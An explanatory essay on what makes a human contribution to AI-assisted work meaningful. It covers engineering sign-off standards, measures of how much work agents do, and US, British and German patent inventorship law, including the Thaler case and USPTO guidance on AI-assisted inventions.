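# Testing whether human contribution to AI-assisted work is meaningful

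## What would make a human contribution to AI-assisted work meaningful?

AI-assisted work is any invention, text, program, analysis or decision that a person produces with substantial output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The person may have directed and understood the work, or may only have signed it. Patent law, copyright, data protection, the law of armed conflict and the licensing of engineers all depend on some version of this distinction. Patent law has the most developed criteria, because a valid patent needs a human inventor.

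An engineer might, for example, ask an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own) to design a footbridge. She gives it the span, the expected load and a survey of the site, and an hour later she has drawings and calculations. She reads them, sees nothing wrong and signs. The client can tell from her signature that a qualified person takes responsibility for the bridge, but not how much of the design is hers or whether she could explain the deck's thickness.

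*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes a similar case. An environmental engineer used AI tools to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board accepted that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, though it faulted the handling of the client's data and the lack of citations. It decided that the engineer had not kept "responsible charge" of the plans, the profession's term for the authority an engineer must have over work before signing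 it. NSPE's definition excludes anyone who reviews drawings afterwards without having taken part in the design.

The two halves of the opinion don't quite fit together. A machine drafted both the report and the plans, and the report was acceptable mostly because it was carefully checked afterward. The definition suggests that equally careful checking would not have made the plans acceptable, but the board's complaints about insufficient review suggest that it might have. The question is difficult because a signature can stand for several different things.

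### Causing, directing, understanding and answering

A person can cause, direct, understand or answer for a result, and any of these can occur without the others. She causes it if it would have been different, or would not exist, without what she did. She directs it if she sets the aims and limits of the work and can change the work's course while it is under way. She understands it if she can explain why it is the way it is and what would happen if part of it were changed. She answers for it if other people can demand an explanation, a correction or compensation from her when it goes wrong.

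Causing the work to happen is the least demanding form of contribution. For example, an office assistant pastes a colleague's request for a footbridge design into an AI agent and presses a key. There would be no design that afternoon without her, but she chose none of its aims, could not explain it and will never be questioned about it.

A person can direct the work without contributing in other ways. Suppose a project manager tells the agent to use steel because the firm always does, and checks each draft for it. The agent would have picked steel anyway, so her instruction changed nothing. She cannot say why steel suits the site, and somebody else will sign. She is still directing the work because she would have sent back a timber draft, and much ordinary supervision consists of having this power to intervene. One could object that direction has to make a difference to count as direction.

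A student who works through the finished calculations a year later may understand every line without having caused or directed any of the work, or being accountable for it. A company director may be accountable for a bridge she has never seen. Something similar already happens in offices. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI in healthcare, finance and management, describes systems in finance that act as arbiters, making decisions that workers then have to explain.

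*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) gives two further cases in which one sense holds without another. A scholar reviewing a paper may submit model-written objections that she cannot evaluate, yet remain formally responsible for them. A journalist may fully understand and stand behind an article but still lose professional credit once colleagues learn that AI helped.

The purpose of the signature determines which of the four matter. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) requires three of them. The signer must be able to change or reject work in progress (directing), and to answer questions about it and reproduce the output without any AI program (understanding). She is also completely responsible for the work, however much of it the AI did (answering). The guidelines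 don't require the engineer to do any minimum share of the drawing or calculating herself. They build on a state rule (reproduced on Justia) that forbids a signature without "direct control and personal supervision". The footbridge engineer would probably fail, however attentively she read the design, because she took no part until it was finished.

Counting a person's actions would not show whether their contribution was meaningful either. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that someone may enter many prompts, generate many versions and make the final choice while still only choosing among options the system supplied. For Cao, authorship depends on whether the person's reasons shape the work as it develops, not on how much manual work they did or whether they had the first idea or the final say. This is a philosophical argument about creative work, and Cao does not claim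 that the condition is enough for authorship. The condition is also more relevant to some kinds of work than others. Readers of a novel may care a great deal whose reasons shaped it, but people crossing a footbridge care more that somebody understood the loads.

### Models, agents, patents and oversight

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, code or other material in response to a request, or prompt. Its developers train it on a very large collection of examples, from which it learns statistical patterns. A text model builds its output piece by piece, drawing each piece from a range of likely continuations, so the same prompt can give different results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

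An AI agent puts such a model inside software that lets it search files, run calculations, start other programs, observe the results and choose the next step. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) distinguishes agents from image generators by how predictable they are. Someone using an image generator can't foresee the picture but knows that it will produce one. Someone using an agent may not foresee the steps it takes either. In the paper's example, two researchers ask an agent about the efficacy of climate policy. One gets a report built on econometric models and the other gets one about political feasibility, because the agent came across different journals. The footbridge will likewise involve many small choices about bolts, tolerances and margins that nobody asked for and that the engineer may never notice.

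Agents now do a large amount of work with little human input, above all in software. Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude writes 90% of the code at Anthropic, the company that develops it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the company's figures for August. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, and took part in more than 90% of the research, although none of the work the company measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screened every action before it took effect, more than a billion decisions in the month, and blocked about one in 47,000. People could hardly have done this screening themselves, since at ten seconds per decision it would take about 17,000 full-time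 reviewers.

Elsewhere, people do more of the work themselves. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026. Full delegation was most common in designing software and computer systems, but even there only 10% of workers had AI do all or nearly all of the task. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. That figure is hard to interpret, because a worker might leave a draft unchanged after checking it closely and finding it good, or without reading it at all.

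Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a finer measure, based on about 400,000 interactive coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The study leaves out non-interactive use, where the human share is presumably lower, and the percentages don't measure how well people understood the resulting code.

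A patent is a temporary right, granted by a state, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the applicant publishes how the invention works. Its claims are numbered sentences that define what the patent protects. If the footbridge had a new kind of joint, claim 1 might cover the joint and claim 2 the same joint with a rubber seal. Inventorship is judged separately for each claim, so a person might have contributed the seal in claim 2 but nothing to claim 1. In US law, inventorship depends on conception, the forming of the complete idea in the inventor's mind.

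Human oversight means that a person monitors, checks and, where needed, overrides an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight overlaps with contribution, but a person can do one without the other. An inspector who stops a dangerous design has overseen it well without adding anything to it, while an inventor can supply the central idea and never look at what the agent builds from it.

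### Who needs an answer

Patent offices have to decide whether the people named on an application invented anything, and courts may have to decide again years later, when a competitor sued for infringement has a strong incentive to challenge the patent. European data-protection law restricts decisions that a machine alone makes about people, such as whether to give them credit. Regulators of automated decisions worry that a company could avoid this restriction by paying an employee to approve each output. Armed forces need to know whether a commander responsible for an attack really controlled the weapon, a question debated under the name "meaningful human control".

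Journals and conferences rely on authors and reviewers to take responsibility for what they submit. Ye describes a 2026 reviewing track at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, that prohibited language models. The organisers used hidden prompts to identify violations, then rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Ye objects that detecting that a reviewer used a model shows little about which judgments she handed over to it, or whether she could defend them.

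Some authors now volunteer an account of what they contributed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, credits Claude in its contribution statement with formalising the mathematical model, writing all the simulation code, searching the literature, drafting the text and making every figure. The human author supplied the original observation and the core hypothesis, directed the research, evaluated the claims and took responsibility for errors. If the statement is accurate, and readers have only the author's word for that, the author directed the work, understood it and answered for it, but did rather little of the execution.

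Employers have usually avoided this question by judging the product. According to *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of generative AI at work, they infer from an adequate deliverable that somebody has adequately done the work behind it. That inference fails when an AI agent can produce an adequate deliverable unaided. The study concludes that workplaces need to specify which acts a worker may not delegate and which kinds of involvement must remain open to inspection. Open-source software projects, which take code from strangers, have begun to do so. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 88 of 118 projects' AI policies require a human in the contribution process, typically one who has reviewed the code and can explain it. However, maintainers receive only the code, which doesn't show them whether that review took place.

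### Five marks of a workable test

It is easy to write a rule that people must contribute meaningfully. A test that anyone can apply needs five further properties.

1. It separates real from nominal contribution. A form that asks only whether someone used AI fails here, because the reviewer who had a model polish her sentences and the reviewer who submitted a model's objections unread both tick "yes".

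2. Different assessors agree. Two examiners with the same file should usually reach the same verdict. NSPE's contrast between thorough and cursory review works for its own facts, but many real reviews will fall somewhere between the two.

3. The evidence can be obtained. A test may turn on what went on in somebody's head, or on a chat log that nobody kept.

4. It is hard to fake. People will learn what assessors look for, and an agent can help them to produce it.

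5. It is worth its cost. The cost includes the assessor's time and the worker's, and also side effects: Ye points out that process records can serve as surveillance, and that workers who expect a penalty for disclosure will move to private tools and hide what they do.

There is a dispute about whether evidence can separate human from machine contributions. Mukherjee and Chang hold that agents entangle the two so closely that attributing particular elements to either is in many cases practically impossible, and that the law may therefore have to treat them as equivalent. If they are right, any test that sorts the parts of a finished work by origin will be hard to apply. Their argument is weaker against a test of understanding, because an assessor can question the engineer without knowing who first thought of the joint. Sorting is also sometimes feasible. Anthropic's classifier used transcripts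 to assign decisions to the human or the AI, although a model's reading of a transcript falls some way short of proof. The person's own account is weaker evidence still. Ye cites work by Kim and colleagues suggesting that AI shapes many lower-level requirements without users always recognising it, so even an honest person may claim too much.

The marks also conflict with each other. North Carolina's requirement that an engineer be able to reproduce the output without AI is hard to fake if somebody actually makes her do it, but doing it would use up much of the time the agent saved. That may be worth the time for a footbridge, but it is plainly too much for an internal sales chart. A short contribution statement might be enough for the chart, although the agent could write that too.

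## What must a person do to count as an inventor?

Under the US Patent Act, an inventor is the individual who "invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention", or any of the people who did so jointly. Fellmeth, a legal scholar, complains that this definition, which Congress added in 2011, only causes more confusion. Judges have had to work out what inventing means, above all at the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases. They hold that the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. A patent that names the wrong inventors is invalid unless its owner can correct the error.

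### Having the complete idea

Courts hold that conception requires a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The Federal Circuit gave the leading explanation in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a dispute over AZT, the first drug approved to treat AIDS.

Suppose an engineer wants a footbridge joint that lets the deck expand in hot weather without rattling. That is only a goal, and deciding to test a dozen kinds of rubber until one lasts is only a research plan. To conceive the joint, she must settle on a particular solution, such as two sliding plates with a seal of a certain shape between them. Her idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build the joint without extensive research or experimentation. Finally, she must be able to describe it in detail, including every feature in the patent claim,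 because otherwise she cannot prove that she had the complete invention in mind.

In October 1984 a scientist at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome picked AZT, a known compound, for tests against two mouse viruses, and it worked well. By 6 February 1985 the company had a draft patent application that explained how to prepare the drug and what doses to give people with HIV, but nobody there had yet tested it on HIV. The company sent a sample under a code name to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where scientists had a test using live virus and human cells. On 20 February they reported that AZT worked. Two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, later argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors, because before their test the company had only hoped the drug would work. Barr had taken a licence from the government, so it expected to be able to sell AZT if the argument succeeded.

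The court rejected the argument for five of the six patents. The company's scientists had chosen a particular drug for a particular disease and could say how to use it. An inventor doesn't have to know that her invention will work, and her reasons for choosing it don't matter. Barr and Novopharm wanted to show that the mouse tests were a poor guide to HIV, but the judges considered this irrelevant. Conception requires an inventor to know exactly what her invention is, but she doesn't have to be able to explain why it works.

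The sixth patent claimed the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. No document from before the patient trials recorded that the company's scientists expected this, and an NIH scientist testified that nobody had known whether the cells could recover. The court sent this patent back for further proceedings because it mattered whether these inventors had had the idea, not whether it would have been obvious to others. Judge Lourie dissented. He thought the rise in T-cells was an inevitable result of treating HIV with AZT, and compared the ruling to counting the use of aspirin for pain and the way aspirin relieves pain as two inventions. He may well have been right about the biology, but a scientist can think of a treatment without thinking of all its effects, and when a patent claims one of them separately, it is fair to ask who thought of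 it.

### Building and testing it

Reduction to practice means making the invention, or carrying it out, and finding that it works. An applicant can also reduce an invention to practice "constructively", by filing an application that describes it fully enough. Reducing an invention to practice normally doesn't make anybody an inventor, however much skill it takes. The NIH scientists used a cell line that they had patented themselves, and very few other people could have interpreted the results. The court accepted that they were more than a "pair of hands" for the company. But their tests were brief and confirmed what the draft application already described, so they had helped to reduce the invention to practice but not to conceive it.

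Sometimes an inventor can't complete the idea without the experiment. Lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. In one older case that the Federal Circuit discussed, two parties each claimed to have been first to use certain known compounds as insecticides. Until their tests succeeded, neither knew which insects the compounds would kill or how to apply them. In another case, scientists claimed a gene for a human protein before they knew the gene's sequence. Courts hold that conceiving a chemical substance requires knowing its structure and a way to make it. The structure of AZT was already known, but the gene's sequence was not, so the scientists hadn't conceived the gene until experiments revealed its sequence.

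Barr and Novopharm argued that these cases support a broader rule that nobody working in an unpredictable field conceives an invention until she has good reason to expect success. The court rejected this rule. HIV research was highly unpredictable in 1985, but the company's idea was settled. Uncertainty counts against an inventor when it concerns the idea itself, which may show when experiments fail and she has to keep changing the idea.

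Lourie objected to this as well. He thought later failures cannot undo an idea somebody has already had, and that the majority had failed to distinguish between having an idea, proving it and making it work. He is right if the majority meant that a failed experiment changes the past. Their position is easier to defend as a point about evidence, because someone who redesigns her joint eight times probably did not have the final joint in mind at the start.

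### Knowing that it will work

The same question arose in a long dispute over CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing system in which a strand of RNA guides a protein to a chosen place in the DNA. The University of California, the University of Vienna and Emmanuelle Charpentier claimed to have been first to invent a version that works in eukaryotic cells, such as those of plants and animals. So did the Broad Institute, with MIT and Harvard. Both sides had filed before the US began giving priority to the first applicant, so the older rule applied. The first side to reduce the invention to practice would win unless the other proved that it had conceived the invention earlier and then worked diligently on it.

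Martin Jinek, on the California side, described the system in his notebook on 1 March 2012. That August a collaborator found that one of about 30 treated zebrafish embryos had no eyes, the sign of a successful edit, but a colleague warned that they "shouldn't be overexcited now". At about the same time, a test in human cells gave a promising result, but students couldn't repeat it for two months. In October Jennifer Doudna, who led the work with Charpentier and Jinek, called the latest results "disappointing" and wondered whether the design of the guide RNA was the cause. By then Feng Zhang at Broad had submitted a paper reporting success.

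In 2022 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the patent office, ruled for Broad, relying heavily on these expressions of doubt. The Federal Circuit's *The Broad Institute, Inc. v. the Regents of the University of California* (2025) set aside the ruling on conception, holding that the board had wrongly required the California scientists to know that their system would work. The court said doubts matter only if they lead the inventors to change the original idea in substance. The board should also have asked whether routine methods were enough to get from the notebook to a working system, and considered other people's successes. Five outside laboratories had reported editing eukaryotic DNA between July and December 2012. According to the court, an inventor needs more than a general hope but does not need certainty. The court left the board to decide who had conceived the invention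 first.

Sherkow (2025), in *A "Bare Hope of A Result"*, accuses the court of the same mistake it had found in the board's ruling, confusing conception with reduction to practice. He argues that conception is mental and reduction to practice is physical, so other laboratories' success cannot show what Jinek was thinking. He also finds the decision hard to reconcile with the same court's 2018 holding that the California scientists had no reasonable expectation of success in eukaryotic cells.

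The first criticism seems too strong. Conception has always been defined partly by what other people could do, namely whether someone of ordinary skill could build the thing from the idea. Other people's success is therefore relevant, but only if they used ordinary skill. Zhang combined California's guide RNA with a Cas9 system of his own design and with techniques that he said he had already developed, so his success is weaker evidence than it first appears.

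On 26 March 2026 the board ruled for Broad again. IPWatchdog's *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case* (2026) reports its finding that a person of ordinary skill would have needed extensive research to get from the California idea to a working system. The California inventors were still identifying important aspects of the invention after Broad had succeeded. Tesfaye's *PTAB Reaffirms Broad’s Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference* reports that the California side appealed in May. The notebook is dated and detailed, dozens of emails survive, and both sides have excellent lawyers, yet 14 years later they still disagree about whether the notebook page records a complete idea. This suggests that assessors may struggle to agree, though few inventions are this valuable or this hard to get working.

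### Contributing part of an invention

Most inventorship disputes are about who belongs on the list. By statute, joint inventors need not work in the same place or at the same time, contribute equally, or contribute to every claim. The usual test for whether someone's part was large enough comes from the Federal Circuit's *Pannu v. Iolab Corp* (1998). Jaswant Pannu had designed a plastic lens for cataract patients, with loops at the ends of its supports so that they wouldn't snag on the eye. William Link, who ran a lens manufacturer, suggested making it from a single piece of plastic. Pannu patented a one-piece lens in his own name and later sued another manufacturer, Iolab, which replied that the patent was invalid without Link. The court held that a jury could reasonably find Link to be an inventor. A joint inventor must meet three conditions, now known as the Pannu factors:

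1. She contributes in some significant way to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice.
2. Her contribution to the claimed invention is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention.
3. She does more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

The words "or its reduction to practice" in the first condition don't fit easily with the treatment of the NIH scientists. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) quotes the Federal Circuit's statement, from earlier in 1998, that each joint inventor must "generally contribute to the conception". The AZT judges allowed that experimenters could qualify too, if their work helps the group arrive at the idea. Running a test that someone else specified would rarely be enough.

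The clearest case on the first condition is the Federal Circuit's *In re VerHoef* (2018). Jeff VerHoef built a harness for his dog, which dragged a hind paw after surgery. He realised that the harness would work better if it were connected to the toes, and mentioned this to his vet, Alycia Lamb, who suggested a strap in a figure eight around the toes and lower leg. VerHoef made the strap, adjusted it and got it to work. They applied for a patent together, fell out, and then filed nearly identical applications on the same day, each claiming to be the sole inventor. VerHoef had found the problem, but he lost because Lamb had come up with the figure-eight strap, which was an essential feature of the claim.

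VerHoef conceded that the loop was Lamb's idea but argued that he had kept "intellectual domination" of the project. He took the phrase from a 1965 patent office decision about a sanitary napkin. Under that decision, an inventor who stayed in charge could accept someone else's suggestion, even the key one, and remain the inventor. The court called the phrase vague and declined to endorse it. The 1965 case also differed because nobody could establish who had first suggested the disputed stitching. VerHoef had directed the work throughout, chosen what to try and done all the building. None of this made him the inventor of the loop, although he could still have been a joint inventor.

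Lamb's contribution took one sentence in a therapy session, so the third condition cannot depend on how long someone talks or how hard she works. In Hess, decided in 1997, two doctors were looking for a material for the balloon on a catheter that opens blocked arteries. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems, Inc*, an engineer at a plastics company suggested its heat-shrinkable tubing and demonstrated how to form a balloon from it. He was not a joint inventor because, according to LexPlug, another case summary, he was unfamiliar with the procedure and had only explained the properties of an existing product. Lamb, by contrast, proposed a shape for this particular harness. The distinction makes sense, but it is small. Showing two doctors how to turn tubing into a balloon is not very different from telling a man how to loop a strap, and Link's suggestion of a single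 piece of plastic falls somewhere between them.

The second condition decided a dispute over a patent held by Hormel, a food company, on precooking bacon in two steps, a gentle preheating and then a hotter stage. Hormel had consulted an equipment maker, where David Howard came up with preheating in an infrared oven. A trial court made him a joint inventor because one claim included that option, but the Federal Circuit reversed in 2023. Manatt's *No Joint Inventorship When Contribution Is Insignificant* explains that the patent mentioned infrared only twice, once in the description as an alternative to a microwave oven and once in a list within a claim. Schwabe's *HIP, Inc. v. Hormel Foods Corp* (2023) points out that the judges accepted Howard's account of what he had contributed and measured its importance entirely from the text of the patent. This makes the test easy to apply, but it also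 gives some power to whoever drafts the patent, since a company could make a collaborator's idea look minor by mentioning it only once, in passing.

A person can still count as an inventor when the patent's claims do not mention their contribution. In the Federal Circuit's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute v. Ono Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2020), the patents covered cancer treatments that stop tumours from switching off the immune system. Tasuku Honjo had discovered PD-1, a receptor on immune cells. Gordon Freeman and Clive Wood, who worked with him for about a year, found a molecule called PD-L1 that binds to it. Wood showed that the binding suppresses the immune response, and Freeman showed that several human tumours carry PD-L1. Honjo then patented the treatments without naming them as inventors. The claims of one patent never mention PD-L1, but without knowing about it nobody would have had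 a reason to block PD-1 in a cancer patient. The court called their findings "significant building blocks" and upheld an order to add both men to all six patents.

Ono, which held Honjo's rights, argued that Freeman and Wood had not taken part in the experiments that led directly to the invention, and that their findings were already public by the time anyone conceived it. The court answered that collaborators need not share a single moment of conception, and that publishing part of a complex invention a few weeks earlier doesn't erase the contribution. Otherwise, a collaborator who met the first two conditions could fail the third just by publishing her finding, because it would then be part of the state of the art.

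These decisions are more consistent than one would expect from three such vague conditions. That may be partly because Judge Lourie wrote the opinions in the lens, harness and cancer drug cases and sat on the panel in the bacon case.

### A test for comparing people

The Pannu factors help courts distinguish people who should be named on a patent from people who only helped. The third factor refers to "the real inventors", so it presupposes that there are some. A joint inventor needs only part of the conception because her colleagues supply the rest. Lamb did not have to think of the elastic cord, and VerHoef did not have to think of the loop, because together they had the whole harness in mind. A sole inventor must have every feature of the claim in mind herself.

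The same contribution can therefore be enough for a member of a team but too little for someone working alone. The factors contain no rule for cases where the named people together came up with only part of the idea, because with human collaborators the solution was to add whoever came up with the rest as an inventor. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) limits the factors to questions of inventorship among natural persons.

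The factors also don't set a minimum. The Federal Circuit has repeated that there is no "explicit lower limit" on the amount or quality of a joint inventor's contribution. Judges can usually manage without one because they can compare the contribution with the rest of the invention. Howard's infrared oven seemed minor compared with a two-step cooking method that Hormel had refined without him. Without that comparison, it would be harder to say whether the oven was a significant idea.

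### Proving what was in someone's mind

Courts require evidence beyond an inventor's own word that she conceived an invention, preferably a record from the time that would enable a skilled person to make it. Conception occurs in the mind, and the record is evidence of it. In the AZT case, the company's draft patent application provided this evidence because it was specific and came before the news from NIH.

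A document is better evidence of when an idea existed than of who had it. The company also relied on its plan for the first patient trial, which included instructions for doctors to monitor T-cells. Novopharm replied that NIH scientists had helped to write the plan, and the Federal Circuit agreed that their involvement weakened the plan as evidence. A co-author of a document needs further proof to claim to be the sole inventor of what it describes.

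The burden of proof also favours the inventors already named on a patent. Adding an omitted inventor to an issued patent requires clear and convincing evidence, which the Federal Circuit describes as a heavy burden. Patent examiners generally presume that an application names the right people. VerHoef's application was a rare exception, and the evidence against him was his own affidavit, which recounted his conversation with Lamb. If he had left out that conversation and Lamb had not filed her own application, the examiner would probably have had little reason to object. Requiring corroboration makes it difficult to backdate an idea but is much less effective at revealing undisclosed help.

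### The British and German rules

British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. In *Yeda v Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (2007), the House of Lords took this to mean the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. Contributing a feature of a claim is not enough, because claims often include features that everyone in the field already knew. A British court would identify what was inventive about Reilly's harness and then ask who had thought of it, whereas the Federal Circuit starts from the wording of the claim. Lamb would probably qualify under both approaches, because VerHoef had told the patent office that the shape of the loop set his harness apart from earlier ones.

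German courts ask whether a person made a creative contribution to the invention. The contribution need not be inventive by itself, but it must have influenced the overall success, so Howard's oven would probably not count. Work that someone did purely on another person's instructions doesn't count either. However, giving the instructions does not make someone the inventor of something she never thought of.

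## How has patent law treated inventions made with AI?

All these rules assume that the idea came from a person. In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, filed two US patent applications for inventions that he said did not come from a person. The applications, for a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container", named his program DABUS as the sole inventor. In place of a surname, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He submitted the inventor's oath on the program's behalf, and a document that purported to transfer its rights to himself. The patent office asked him to name a valid inventor, but he went to court instead.

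The Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The judges said they did not need to consider the nature of invention, because the statute defines an inventor as an "individual" and the Supreme Court had held that this word ordinarily means a human being. The Patent Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to make a sworn statement of belief. Thaler argued that patents for AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the court dismissed this as speculative.

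The court expressly left open whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help. Thaler maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, and the patent office did not dispute this, so the judges had no human contribution to assess.

### The 2024 guidance

In February 2024, the USPTO issued guidance for examiners, which does not have the force of law. It said a person could patent an AI-assisted invention if she had contributed significantly to it. Examiners would judge significance using the Pannu factors, the three conditions that courts apply to joint inventors. The office acknowledged that courts generally use these factors for two or more people, but said "it follows" that someone working alone with AI must meet them too.

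This does not obviously follow, because a lone engineer has no colleagues to supply the rest of an idea. If an AI system supplies it instead, part of the idea has no human source. The office knew this, since it accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor, but it was still prepared to let the engineer have the whole claim.

Five principles explained how to apply the factors:

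1. Using AI does not cancel a person's own contribution.
2. Recognising a problem or having a general goal is not conception, so someone who merely presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor. However, she could contribute significantly through the way she constructs a prompt to draw out a particular solution.
3. Building the invention is not enough. Nor, necessarily, is recognising that an output is valuable, especially if its use would be apparent to others in the field. Someone who changes the output significantly may be an inventor, and so may someone whose successful experiment completes the idea.
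4. A person who develops an essential building block may be an inventor even if she takes no part in later steps. In some situations this includes designing or training an AI system for a specific problem.
5. Owning or overseeing an AI system does not by itself make anybody an inventor.

The office drew most of this from disputes between people. The last principle, for example, comes from VerHoef's failed argument that he had kept "intellectual domination" over the dog harness. One new consequence was that applicants had to cancel or amend any claim to which no human had contributed significantly, because there was nobody to add to the list of inventors.

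### Five versions of a toy car part

The USPTO illustrated the principles with an imaginary transaxle, the unit that combines a car's gearbox and axle. Ruth and Morgan, two engineers at a toy company, want one for a remote-control car and ask an AI system called Puerto5 for help. USPTO slides from March 2024 set out the first three of the example's five versions. *P"Ai"TENTS* (McCrackin, 2024), a law professor's presentation, covers all five.

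In the first example, the engineers type "Create an original design for a transaxle for a model car" and ask for a schematic and a description. Puerto5 produces a casing in two separable parts, with a removable transmission inside and axle shafts extending from it. The engineers review the design and agree that it should work, and the company applies for a patent with claim 1 covering the design. Neither engineer is an inventor, because their prompt only restates the problem of needing a transaxle, and approving the design adds nothing to its conception.

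Morgan next builds the transaxle, following the schematic exactly and choosing steel, a common material for the purpose. Claim 2 covers the same design with a steel casing. There is still no inventor, because building the transaxle is reduction to practice and the choice of steel is insignificant compared with the rest of the design.

The result changes when the engineers redesign the casing. They ask Puerto5, the AI system, for alternatives, and it suggests a casing that splits along a horizontal plane instead of a vertical one. To make this version work, they run some experiments, then lengthen the casing, put the transmission in its lower two thirds and move the split into its upper third. Morgan also designs a clip to hold the transmission in place. Both engineers are inventors of claim 3, which covers the new arrangement, although they started from the AI system's suggestion.

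Morgan then describes the new design to Puerto5 and asks how to manufacture it. It suggests a conventional method, milling the casing from aluminium on a computer-controlled machine. Claim 4 covers the transaxle of claim 3 made in aluminium, and Ruth and Morgan are also the inventors of this version.

The engineers get the aluminium claim even though its only new feature came from the machine, whereas the human who chose steel for the casing got no credit for that choice. The results differ because claim 4 includes everything in claim 3, so the office weighed the engineers' redesign against the whole of claim 4. A person who has contributed enough to the main claim can therefore add many AI suggestions in later claims, at least while those suggestions are conventional. The example doesn't show what would happen if the machine's addition were the cleverest part.

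The fifth version concerns Maverick, the engineer who led the creation and training of Puerto5. He trained it on documents from many fields and knew of no particular problem with transaxles, so he is not an inventor.

Unlike Maverick, some people who build a model can qualify as inventors, as the office's second example shows. IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024) describes the example. Marisa, a professor, is looking for a compound that binds to a protein involved in prostate cancer. Raghu, an AI expert, runs candidates through an existing model that scores how strongly each would bind. Marisa picks six, but the best one has unwanted effects, so she and a postdoctoral researcher alter its structure. Marisa and the postdoctoral researcher are the inventors of the altered compound. Neither Raghu nor Lauren, the data scientist who trained the model, is an inventor.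 In an alternative version, Marisa and Raghu devise a new model to generate compounds with the properties that a drug needs in the body, and both are inventors of the resulting compound.

IPKat says there may be a fine line between building a system for a specific problem and building one for a more general problem. The transaxle example has the same difficulty. The engineers change nothing in the steel casing version, but in the redesign they run experiments, settle new proportions and invent a clip. Most real disputes would probably fall between these two versions. For example, the engineers might have picked the horizontal casing from ten outputs and claimed it unchanged, or written two pages of constraints before Puerto5 drew anything. Under the second principle, a prompt could be enough, but none of the five versions contains such a prompt.

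### The 2025 guidance

The USPTO rescinded all of this on 28 November 2025. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) links the change to an order in which President Trump told agencies to review the previous administration's AI policies. The new guidance takes up two pages of the Federal Register, down from nine, and has no worked examples. The USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page now lists the transaxle and cancer drug examples in an archive of material no longer current.

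The new guidance treats AI systems as instruments "analogous to laboratory equipment", to software or to research databases. An AI system is not a person, so it cannot be a joint inventor. The Pannu factors, which test for joint inventorship, therefore do not apply when one human works with AI. Examiners ask only whether that human conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. If several humans worked on the invention, the Pannu factors apply among them as usual.

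Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the patent law blog Patent Docs, see the change as one of emphasis. Both versions rest on the same court decisions, and in their view the new director simply wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. They are right about the tone, but the standard for a lone inventor has also changed. In 2024 she had to make a significant contribution to each claim, whereas now she needs the complete conception of each claim, which seems to be a stricter requirement.

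Whether it is more depends on what conceiving means when a machine produces the design. Suppose Ruth is working alone on the first version of the transaxle. When she types her prompt, she has a goal but no design, so she has not conceived anything. After reading Puerto5's output a minute later, she knows every feature of claim 1 and could describe it well enough for an engineer of ordinary skill to build it. She passes a test she failed in 2024 if she only needs to have the complete idea in mind before filing, but fails again if she must have come up with it herself.

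The guidance has wording that supports both readings. It defines conception as the "formation in the mind of the inventor" of the complete idea. A few lines later, it says the question is whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning all the features in the claim.

If Morgan is brought back, there are two engineers and the Pannu factors apply again, requiring only a significant contribution from each. The office does not say whether the two must supply the whole idea between them. The statute refers to individuals who "collectively" invented something, which suggests that they must. Otherwise, two people who each supplied part of a design, with the machine supplying the rest, could patent it even though neither could have done so alone.

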